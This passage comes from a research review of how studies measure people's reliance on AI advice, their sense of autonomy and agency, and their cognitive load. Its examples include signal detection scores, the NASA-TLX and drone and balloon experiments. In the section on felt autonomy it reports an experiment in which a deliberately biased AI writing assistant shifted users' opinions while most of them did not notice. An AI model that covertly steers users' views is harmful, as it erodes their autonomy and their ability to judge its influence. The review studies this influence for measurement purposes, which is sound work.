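If the disagreements all look alike to the radiologist, the best policy is to follow the AI in all 30, since it is right in two-thirds of them. In that case, the radiologist's only fault is relying on it too little. If the cases differ visibly, the fault is mostly or entirely a failure to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A researcher therefore can't work out the right remedy from the decisions alone.

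This matters for real data, where every case may be different. No two hotel reviews have the same text, so a researcher must decide which reviews belong together before counting how often the AI is right about a particular kind. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark in two ways. The first treats every case as its own kind, so the ideal user in effect knows who is right each time, as in the table's last row. They call this an upper bound, and it brings back much of the hindsight the framework was meant to remove. The second uses an algorithm to group similar cases, which gives a lower bound. Their main results use the upper bound, though they report that the grouped version supports the same conclusions.

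### Three experiments re-analysed

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which used the same data, reports that the AI was right 87% of the time and people without AI 51%. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have done better than the participants in every condition they analysed, and that even an ideal user could have done only slightly better than always following it. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone, because people had so little to add.

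In that experiment, some participants saw the words in a review coloured by their influence on the AI, while others saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people see where the AI was likely to do better than they would. This explanation is puzzling because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't show which ones the AI gets wrong.

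Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test by keeping the AI's accuracy close to that of the participants. The re-analysis covers their four-choice questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. In all four conditions, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source.

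That result is the best argument for the framework. A designer who knew only that people followed the AI too often might add warnings to make them more sceptical. Those warnings would address the smaller loss and might not make people any better at choosing which answers to accept.

The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked 531 members of the public to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested. Each participant judged 40 profiles and had a risk estimate for the last 26. One group saw the estimate at once, and the other gave a first answer before seeing it. The original study found no clear difference in performance between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first came with a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people's overall reliance on the estimates to a more appropriate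 level without helping them choose which ones to accept.

### Following advice more often can raise accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues, whose scores compare how often a person follows the AI with how often it is right, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. For a yes-or-no task, they calculate the accuracy to expect from someone who can't tell good advice from bad:

Expected accuracy = following rate × AI accuracy + (1 − following rate) × (1 − AI accuracy)

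The radiologist's final decisions match 88% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the radiologist had picked which recommendations to follow at random, the expected accuracy would be 72.8%, a little below the actual 76%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, following more of its recommendations at random raises expected accuracy, up to the AI's own 80% when the person follows all of them. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

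Following too much of an AI's advice and following too little have different consequences. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will be less accurate than the AI, however well they choose which advice to follow. Someone who follows more than 90% of the advice can still be more accurate than the AI, unless they follow all of it.

Schoeffer and colleagues treat a following rate equal to the AI's accuracy as optimal, because a person can get every case right only at that rate. That rate is a poor target for a real user. The ideal user in the mammogram example agrees with the AI in 88 cases, the same number as the radiologist, and so would count as over-relying by eight points. In ten of those cases, the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

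One of the experiments they re-analysed shows the same problem with real data. The AI was right 57.1% of the time, and participants without explanations followed 59.6% of its advice. Explanations that highlighted gender-related features lowered this to 56.5%, closer to the supposed optimum, but decision accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but they show that a reliance rate can move towards its target without decisions improving.

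Perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right, so they accept all the good advice and reject all the bad. They must still classify the other 90% of images themselves. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, ends up with 82% accuracy, while Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, ends up with 55%.

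### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is another way to separate how often people accept advice from how well they choose. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, where someone who always says "yes" will catch every tone without having good hearing. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness.

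Berger and colleagues use two rates, both calculated only from cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The hit rate is the share of right advice the person accepts, which is the same as relative AI reliance (RAIR). The false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept, or 100% minus RSR. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

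Sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Response bias, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Higher sensitivity means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. Response bias is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it. The radiologist accepts 60% of both right and wrong advice, so sensitivity is 0 and bias is −0.25. The ideal user accepts 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 1.68 and no bias.

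Unlike Guo and colleagues' method, this one does not require the researcher to decide which cases the person could tell apart, but it assumes that the evidence for and against the advice varies smoothly, following two normal curves. The example has just two kinds of case, so the cautious user gets a sensitivity of only 1.03 despite separating familiar from unusual cases as well as the ideal user does.

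Berger and colleagues applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6. People were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they rejected most of both. In four of the ten datasets, the researchers had to estimate these rates by comparing people who had AI advice with others who did not, so the averages are less certain than one would expect from so many decisions.

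The right remedy varied between tasks. In the hotel-review experiment, where the AI was far more accurate than people, accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. In the task of judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's response bias was already close to neutral, and to gain more from the advice they needed to discriminate much better between correct and incorrect advice.

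Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and their response bias was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change response bias.

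Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", and it shows that equal accuracy can conceal different kinds of error, but it is less clear whether the change was harmful. The baseline in their statistical model was 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. That would be an improvement if missing a theme were as bad as reporting one that wasn't there, but not if a false accusation were much worse than a missed suspect.

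### What the researcher has to know

Guo and colleagues' method needs the person's unaided judgement, because the ideal user chooses between that judgement and the AI's. Lai and Tan's participants did not record their own judgement before seeing the advice, so answers from people who worked without AI have to be used instead. The method also allows only those two choices, so it does not cover a radiologist who settles on a probability between their own estimate and the AI's. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

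The ideal user also knows how reliable the AI is in each kind of case, which a real user has to learn. A radiologist in their first week with the software can't know that it fails on two-thirds of the unusual disagreements. Their discrimination loss may reflect a lack of experience or feedback more than poor judgement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues more generally that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information the person has when deciding.

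The researcher must also know how good or bad each outcome is. The example gives every correct decision the same value. Suppose instead that an unnecessary test does one unit of harm and missing a patient who needs tests does five, and that in all 12 unusual cases the AI recommends further tests and the radiologist does not. A radiologist who rejected the AI's advice would miss four patients, for 20 units of harm, while one who followed it would order eight unnecessary tests, for 8 units. The ideal user would now follow the AI in these cases even though it is wrong in two-thirds of them, but a researcher who counted only accuracy would call that over-reliance.

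Finally, the researcher needs to know the correct answer in enough cases to estimate how often the person and the AI are right. Experimenters can choose cases with known answers, but records from daily work often lack them. A cancer may not appear until years after the mammogram, and if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled.

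## How is a user's autonomy measured?

Researchers have standard formulas for reliance but not for autonomy, partly because they use the word "autonomy" for different things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) from 1990 to 2022 and found that they often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably and seldom define either. Some papers mean the experience of having caused something, others material influence over a situation, and others an outcome that fits the person's values. A radiologist who clicks "accept" on every AI suggestion has caused each result and has the power to change it, but may have contributed no judgement of their own.

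### Competence, values and the feeling of freedom

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines autonomy within one field of skill rather than across a person's whole life, which suits decision support well. The definition has two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own. A radiologist could lose autonomy in reading mammograms but keep it everywhere else. Some losses may be harmless, such as when a programmer can no longer write code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant.

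Competence depends on knowing when to doubt the tool. Radiologists, for example, learn to notice when a patient hasn't held their breath during an MRI scan, and pause it because the images will be inaccurate. AI systems rarely come with such warning signs. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people who can't tell when a system is likely to fail don't know when to check its output, and so lose some control over whether their decisions serve their own aims. Researchers can already measure this part of autonomy fairly well with the sensitivity score from signal detection theory, which shows how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. Losing skills over months or years also threatens competence, but measuring that loss requires longer studies.

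Authentic values are harder to measure because people's values change for many good reasons. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimum condition for such changes. The person must in principle be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. Suppose a hospital's software treats a missed cancer as far worse than an unnecessary test, and after a year of using it a radiologist does too. The change fails the condition if the radiologist has no way of noticing it. If they can notice it and agree with it on reflection, there is little reason to call it a loss of autonomy.

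Buijsman and colleagues treat the psychological need to feel autonomous as separate from both components. Decision-making authority, meaning what a person is able and allowed to do, is different from both the components and this feeling. People can have full authority and still feel controlled, or feel free while the software determines almost every answer. Most existing measures capture either the feeling or the authority, and few capture competence or values.

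### Questionnaires about choice

Many questionnaires on perceived autonomy come from self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. One of them is the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), which psychologists have used in laboratory experiments since the 1980s. Its "perceived choice" scale has seven items, including "I believe I had some choice about doing this activity" and "I felt like I had to do this." People rate how true each one is from 1 to 7. Agreeing with the second item indicates less choice, so researchers reverse its score before averaging all seven:

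Reversed score = 8 − answer

Five of the seven items are reversed. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to use an AI tool, and the radiologist answers 3 to the two ordinary items and 6 to the five reversed ones. Each 6 becomes a 2, and the perceived choice score is (3 + 3 + 5 × 2) ÷ 7 = 2.3, near the bottom of the scale. Reversed items also stop people from getting a high score by agreeing with everything. Someone who carelessly answers 7 throughout scores 2.7, which a researcher could mistake for a lack of choice.

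To check that the items belong together, the developers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer in similar ways. An item usually stays on a scale if its loading (the strength of its link to a scale) is at least 0.6 on that scale and no more than 0.4 on any other. In a 1987 study of competitive sport, McAuley, Duncan and Tammen also found strong support for the inventory's validity. But according to the inventory's documentation, caution is needed because people's reports of effort or interest often have a correlation of only about 0.4 with their behaviour, which means that one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other.

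A more serious problem for decision support is that the items measure whether people chose to do the activity, not whether they made their own choices during it. The radiologist who scored 2.3 had to use the tool but may have made every diagnosis independently. A volunteer in an experiment could score 7 because they were happy to take part, even if they copied every answer from the AI.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) used two items about the decisions themselves. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". The other, a reversed item, was about feeling too restricted by the available actions to make one's own decisions. The 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Every video ended in an emergency, such as a low battery, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions.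 A simulated AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever people did.

The table shows average perceived autonomy on the seven-point scale, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

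| Actions available | After video 1 | After video 5 | After video 9 | After video 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

Over the whole experiment, people with one available action felt less autonomous than people in each of the other groups. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Faas and colleagues report that the effect on autonomy grew over time. It was larger after the later videos than after the first, but it didn't grow steadily. The two-action group scored higher on autonomy than the one-action group by 0.31 points after the first video, 0.99 after the fifth and 0.51 after the last.

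Having four or six actions instead of two didn't clearly raise autonomy scores any further. People with one action could only press the button or let the drone crash, yet their ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. Faas and colleagues raise the ethical concern that, if a little choice is enough to make people feel autonomous, a designer could give them "pseudo-choices" that make almost no practical difference.

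People with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI was always right. Among the other groups, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with accuracy about five percentage points higher. Feeling autonomous might help people perform, but repeated success may instead have made people feel more autonomous, since participants learned after each video whether they had saved the drone.

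### Sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its result. It is narrower than autonomy, since a person can be certain they pressed a button without having had a say in which one. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used a game where students earn a little money each time a balloon on the screen inflates, and lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. Their first experiment compared pumping by hand with pumping by computer. On balloons that didn't burst, the 55 students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 by computer, so they took fewer risks with automation.

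In the second experiment, 43 students each inflated 120 balloons and rated their feeling of control after every one, from 1 to 7. The computer always did the pumping and the students always decided when to stop it. The conditions differed only in how the inflation began:

| Automation | How inflation began | Average feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | The student pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |
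| Low | The student chose the time, the computer chose the key | 4.58 |
| Medium | The computer chose both, the student pressed the key | 4.10 |
| High | The computer started by itself | 3.77 |

The steady fall in these ratings fits other researchers' earlier findings that automation lowers the sense of agency. But students' earnings depended on when they stopped the balloon, and they had the same control over when to stop in all four conditions. Their feeling of control dropped by 1.35 points because the computer took over something that did not affect the result.

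The third experiment gives some evidence that people can feel more in control when they have more useful control. The computer sometimes flashed a warning when a balloon was about halfway to bursting, which gave the 51 students a good idea of when to stop. They rated their control at 3.46 when a warning had a 20% chance of appearing, 3.72 at 50% and 3.91 at 80%. In an earlier study by Vantrepotte and colleagues, operators instead felt more agency when a system was less reliable. Chen and Zhang suggest that the type of error explains the difference. Their system missed dangers, while the earlier one raised false alarms, which may have forced operators to think harder about each case.

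Students also took more risks when they felt more in control. Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of agency explains how automation affects risk-taking, but their data can't establish this because students gave each rating after the balloon had finished inflating. The rating may partly reflect how well that balloon had gone.

### Intentional binding

Ratings depend on people's willingness and ability to report what they felt. Intentional binding is an indirect measure that doesn't ask them about it. In 2002, Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately take an action with a clear effect, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone, the action and its effect seem closer together in time than they really are. When the movement is involuntary, they seem further apart.

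Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe two ways of measuring this. With the Libet clock, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted or when the effect occurred. This shows which of the two events shifted in their perception, but it takes a long time and interferes with tasks that require looking at a screen. With interval estimation, people simply guess the time between the two events:

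Estimation error = estimated interval − actual interval

If a tone follows a key press by 400 milliseconds and the person guesses 350, the error is −50 milliseconds. A negative error indicates binding, which researchers interpret as a feeling of agency.

Didion and colleagues used interval estimation to study people giving instructions to a computer. In their second experiment, a participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character in a game moved that way to gain or lose points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After exclusions, the researchers had data from 47 people.

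The average error for the interval between the key press and the voice was −42 milliseconds, a sign of binding. For the interval between the voice and the movement, it was +31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Choosing the direction made no difference to either result, but it made a large difference to how far people said they had caused the movement. People who had chosen the direction and gained points mostly said they had caused it, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't.

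The two measures therefore give different results for the same event. Here the ratings were more accurate, because people determined where the character went when they pressed the left arrow but not when they pressed the space bar. Didion and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing an immediate feeling of agency, which binding measures, from a judgement that people make afterwards. Earlier experiments also found that the two can differ. When pairs of people worked together to trigger a tone, both showed binding, but only the one who acted first claimed to have caused it.

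Some psychologists dispute that binding measures agency, arguing that people may perceive the time between any cause and its effect as shorter, whether or not they acted themselves. The experiment by Didion and colleagues gives some evidence against this, because the voice appeared to cause the movement, yet binding occurred only after the key press. But it is hard to tell what the interval after the voice measures, because the participant did nothing to start it. The analysis also used errors adjusted for the length of the interval. Such errors normally average zero across the experiment, so a negative value may only mean that people's estimates shortened one interval more than the other. The researchers say that unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern in their first experiment, which used a simpler task.

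Even if binding measures agency, it is of little use for decisions such as diagnoses. The method works with intervals of less than a second, but a radiologist may spend minutes on an image and not learn the result for months. Binding is therefore unlikely to show whether a radiologist still makes the diagnosis, though it could show whether a button feels responsive.

### What people are able and allowed to decide

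A researcher can examine decision-making authority without asking users how they feel, by recording which options the software removes, whether the user can revise or refuse its recommendation, whether a refusal takes effect, and what the user loses by refusing. In the drone experiment, the number of available actions was one such measure.

A right to override a system means little if people are punished for using it. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. Doctors can prescribe more than it advises, but the system then labels them overprescribers, which can put their medical licences at risk. A doctor might legitimately disagree with it because its data can include painkillers that a patient bought for a pet.

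Workarounds can also show that users have lost authority. Strich and colleagues studied loan officers whose job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants what it decided. Some manipulated the data to get the decision they wanted. An audit that only compared final decisions with the AI's output would have found perfect agreement.

Researchers also need to know how much involvement people want. Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale to measure this in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The scale rates tasks from H1, where the AI needs no human involvement, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey that adopts the scale, calls H3 "equal partnership". H1 and H2 count as automation, and H3 to H5 count as augmentation, where the AI supports a person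 who remains important to the task. Shao and colleagues applied the scale to 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

The scale measures people's role in a task. A high rating may mean that workers want to stay involved because they enjoy the task, or that the AI does it badly without them. The second reason becomes weaker as AI improves, but the first may not. The scale also doesn't measure how much authority people have once their employer installs a system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes this criticism of research on workers' preferences in general. One remedy would be to rate each task twice, once for the involvement workers want and once for the involvement they have, and report the gap.

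### Does felt autonomy track the AI's influence?

People seem to notice when software takes their options away. In the drone experiment, they felt less autonomous when they had only one action left. People are much worse at noticing that software has changed their opinions, and they can feel autonomous in work that has almost no effect.

The best evidence on work that has little effect comes from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Their job included overseeing an AI assistant that helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The autonomy items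 used a five-point scale and covered whether the work let tutors decide the order of tasks, make many decisions on their own and work independently.

The tutors rated their autonomy highly throughout. They could decide which problems to look for and develop their own guidelines, although some wanted more flexible ways to give feedback. But their comments changed the assistant only once in the three months, when the researchers used them to revise its instructions in week 9. In both workshops, tutors complained that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The autonomy items measured only how freely the tutors could work, so the high ratings didn't reflect how little influence they had over the system they were supposed to oversee.

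Eight people are too few for statistical tests. The tutors knew that their influence was doubtful and said so when they had the chance, so the result doesn't mean that they were deceived. The questions were poorly chosen, and an item such as "my feedback changes how the assistant behaves" might have revealed the problem in the first month.

A better questionnaire can't solve the problem when people don't know the AI has influenced them. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people were more likely than a control group to take the assistant's side, both in their posts and when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% of those whose existing view matched the bias noticed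 it, and only 30% of those whose view contradicted it.

This is indirect evidence about felt autonomy, because noticing a bias is different from feeling free. It is also weaker evidence of inauthentic values than it first appears, because Buijsman and colleagues require that people be able to become aware of a change, and the figures show only that most participants did not. A follow-up could tell participants about the bias and ask whether they still held the opinion. If most kept it after thinking it over, the assistant would have persuaded them without their noticing, but they would have endorsed the result.

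The experiment shows how to measure influence that people can't report. The researchers compared people who had the biased assistant with people who didn't, so they didn't have to ask whether anyone felt influenced. Two-step studies similarly measure the influence of a single recommendation by recording the person's answer before and after the advice. Neither method shows whether the influence was good or bad.

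Long-term users often report that AI gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used diaries, interviews and observation to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most described becoming more capable, and serious errors seldom discouraged them. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

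Some of these gains may be real. One participant attributed higher pay to AI's help with emails and meetings, and another used it to judge whether clinicians were qualified to support his autistic son. But Beacock and colleagues didn't test whether participants had become more capable. They also recruited only people who already used chatbots daily, which excluded anyone who had stopped because they felt less in control. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes a chatbot. They warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability, and some participants shared this worry. One man valued AI's help with data analysis but had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

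## How is cognitive burden measured?

Researchers estimate cognitive load by asking people about it, watching how they perform, or recording signals from their bodies. When a chatbot does a simple sum, it saves its user effort but also does some of the user's thinking.

### Load from the task and load from the tool

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller set out in 1988, distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented. Rejc (2026), in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, notes that extraneous load matters most to interface designers because they can change it. Dense breast tissue makes a mammogram intrinsically hard to read, whereas software that hides its suggestion behind three menus adds extraneous load.

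Checking AI output doesn't fit neatly into either category. It exists only because of the tool, but unlike searching through menus, it serves a purpose. Removing all checking would reduce load but probably increase over-reliance.

Comparing work with and without a tool shows only the net change in load. If a radiologist's load score falls by 20 points because the AI speeds up the search for suspicious areas, and rises by 15 because its suggestions need checking, the measured drop is only five points. To separate these effects, the researcher could ask about searching and checking separately, or keep the images the same and vary how much checking the AI's output requires.

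### The NASA Task Load Index

The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s over three years and more than 40 experiments. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100 by marking a line with 20 equal intervals. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5.

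Here are one radiologist's invented answers after a session of reading mammograms:

| Item | What it asks about | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
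| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| **Total** | | **270** | **15** | **865** |

Researchers can calculate the score with or without the weights:

Raw score = sum of ratings ÷ 6 = 270 ÷ 6 = 45

Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15 = 865 ÷ 15 = 57.7, or about 58

The same answers therefore give a score of 45 or 58, mainly because the raw score gives physical demand the same weight as mental demand. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues call the weighting obsolete in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025) and say that researchers now recommend the raw score. They object, among other things, that the method limits even the most important item to a third of the total weight. But according to MeasuringU, a user-research company, some studies found that raw scores detected differences better than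 weighted scores, some found that they did so less well, and others found no difference.

Either score can hide changes in individual items. Suppose an AI tool cuts the radiologist's time pressure from 60 to 30 but raises frustration from 35 to 65. The raw score stays at 45, although the experience of the work has changed considerably. The weighted score falls to about 54 because this radiologist gave time pressure more weight than frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning from Kosch and colleagues that a combined score may obscure the individual causes of workload. Researchers can avoid this by reporting all six ratings.

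The performance item causes two further problems. Its scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, and NASA warns in its instructions that this order has confused people. Someone who means to report excellent performance with a 10 but marks 90 adds 13 points to their raw score. The item also records how well people think they did. If the radiologist copies the AI's wrong answers and feels confident about them, the performance rating might improve from 40 to 10. This over-reliance would lower the raw score by five points, making the workload look lighter.

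It's also hard to say what counts as a high score. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average was 42 but varied with the technology and the field. In two samples from another review, people who did nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8. Ratings also seem to follow an S-shaped curve, so equal differences in score don't necessarily mean equal differences in load, and a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more load than a score of 60.

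The questionnaire's popularity is not good evidence of its quality. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a catalogue entry that assesses how the scale was developed, says the developers tested validity but lists no report of reliability and no test of whether the items belong together. Babaei and colleagues write that the developers set a maximum of six items partly to keep the questionnaire short.

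### A single question about effort

A shorter option is to ask one question, such as how much mental effort the task took, and use the answer, on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high", as the score. This takes a few seconds, so a researcher can ask after every case. It also leaves out physical demand and frustration, which may have little to do with thinking. But if the score rises, the researcher can't tell whether the image or the software caused the increase.

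When people are asked to rate their cognitive load affects what their ratings mean. Babaei and colleagues distinguish between peak load, average load and the total load accumulated over a task. If a radiologist reads 50 easy images and one very difficult one, a single rating at the end could reflect any mixture of the three. Asking for a rating after each image gives clearer information, but frequent questions interrupt the work.

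### A secondary task and response time

A secondary task measures cognitive load by how much attention a person has left over from the main task. For example, a radiologist reading images presses a pedal whenever a tone sounds. They might take 300 milliseconds to respond when doing nothing else, 420 while reading without AI and 360 while reading with it.

Secondary-task cost = response time during the main task − response time alone

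The delay in responding to the tone is 120 milliseconds without AI and 60 with it, which suggests that the AI left the radiologist more spare attention. The shorter delay does not show how the radiologist used that attention. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the image would also respond quickly to the tone.

The choice of secondary task matters because people seem to have several separate mental resources, each of them limited. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, since reading competes with watching the road. If the secondary task is responding to a tone, it may miss some of the visual load of reading a mammogram. Responding to a visual signal would capture more of that load but interfere more with the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency suggests that the extra task may also cause some of the over-reliance the researcher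 wants to study.

Response time on the main task is easier to collect, because software can record when each case opens and closes. The usual score is the average or median time per case. A faster decision may mean that the case was easy, the AI's advice was useful or the radiologist didn't check the advice. A slower one may mean careful checking, confusion or a phone call. It helps to compare cases of similar difficulty and to record time spent on the image separately from time spent on the AI's output.

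Accuracy is also a poor measure of load, since people often respond to harder work by trying harder. Babaei and colleagues point out that this extra effort can maintain performance, at least for a while. Two radiologists may be equally accurate at the end of a shift even if only one is exhausted.

### Signals from the body

Physiological signals let a researcher track mental effort during a task without interrupting it to ask questions. The four signals in this table are common, but things other than mental effort also affect each of them.

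| Signal | Equipment | Typical score | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Eye-tracking camera | Widening compared with a resting baseline | Brightness of the screen and room |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp | Strength of electrical activity in certain frequency bands, or links between electrodes | Eye movements and muscle tension |
| Near-infrared spectroscopy | Lights and sensors on the head | Change in blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Blood flow in the scalp |
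| Heart-rate variability | Chest strap or ECG electrodes | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Breathing, movement and stress |

Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but usually by only a fraction of a millimetre, and changes in light can have a much larger effect. If a radiologist looks from a dark mammogram to a bright panel of AI suggestions, their pupils will narrow even if the suggestions are hard to assess. Researchers therefore have to keep brightness similar in every condition.

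Heart-rate variability usually falls as mental effort rises. One common score is the square root of the average squared difference between successive heartbeat intervals. If the times between five heartbeats are 800, 840, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 50, and the score is about 41 milliseconds. A real measurement needs more heartbeats, often several minutes' worth, so it can't isolate the mental effort of a ten-second decision. Near-infrared spectroscopy is faster, but the blood oxygen it measures still takes several seconds to respond. EEG responds within a fraction of a second, but it requires careful preparation and analysis.

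These signals are objective in the sense that people don't have to report how they feel, but the researcher must still decide what a change means. A wider pupil could come from the effort of checking the AI's suggestion or of working out where to click.

### Did the tool help, or did the user stop thinking?

Suppose two radiologists start using the same AI tool, and each one's raw NASA-TLX score falls from 45 to 25. One has handed the measuring and labelling to the tool but still examines every image carefully, while the other has stopped examining most of the images.

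Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, explain how a tool can cause the second outcome without anyone intending it. When a system analyses the case and recommends an answer, the user goes from working out the answer to supervising the system. A system that only presents evidence for and against each option leaves the choice to the user, though it still automates part of the analysis. The paper makes a design argument without an experiment, so it shows how disengagement could happen but not how often it does.

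To tell the two radiologists apart, a researcher needs to measure cognitive engagement, which concerns whether a person actively analyses and evaluates the information. Combining it with load gives four possibilities:

| | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low load** | The tool removed tedious work | The user stopped thinking |
| **High load** | The case was hard, or the user checked carefully | The tool was confusing or distracting |

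These are the most likely explanations rather than certain diagnoses. An easy case, for instance, may need little thought with or without a tool.

In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), Fischer and Schraffenberger proposed a questionnaire to measure cognitive engagement. They found that most existing measures were either technically demanding, such as EEG, or designed for students, so they adapted items from seven existing scales. These included scales on how students use technology, confidence in medical decisions and medical students' ability to reflect. The questionnaire's possible dimensions are understanding, confidence, evaluating information, comparing alternatives and reflection. Sample items include "The DSS [decision-support system] helped me to evaluate the recommendation" and "I feel in control of the decision."

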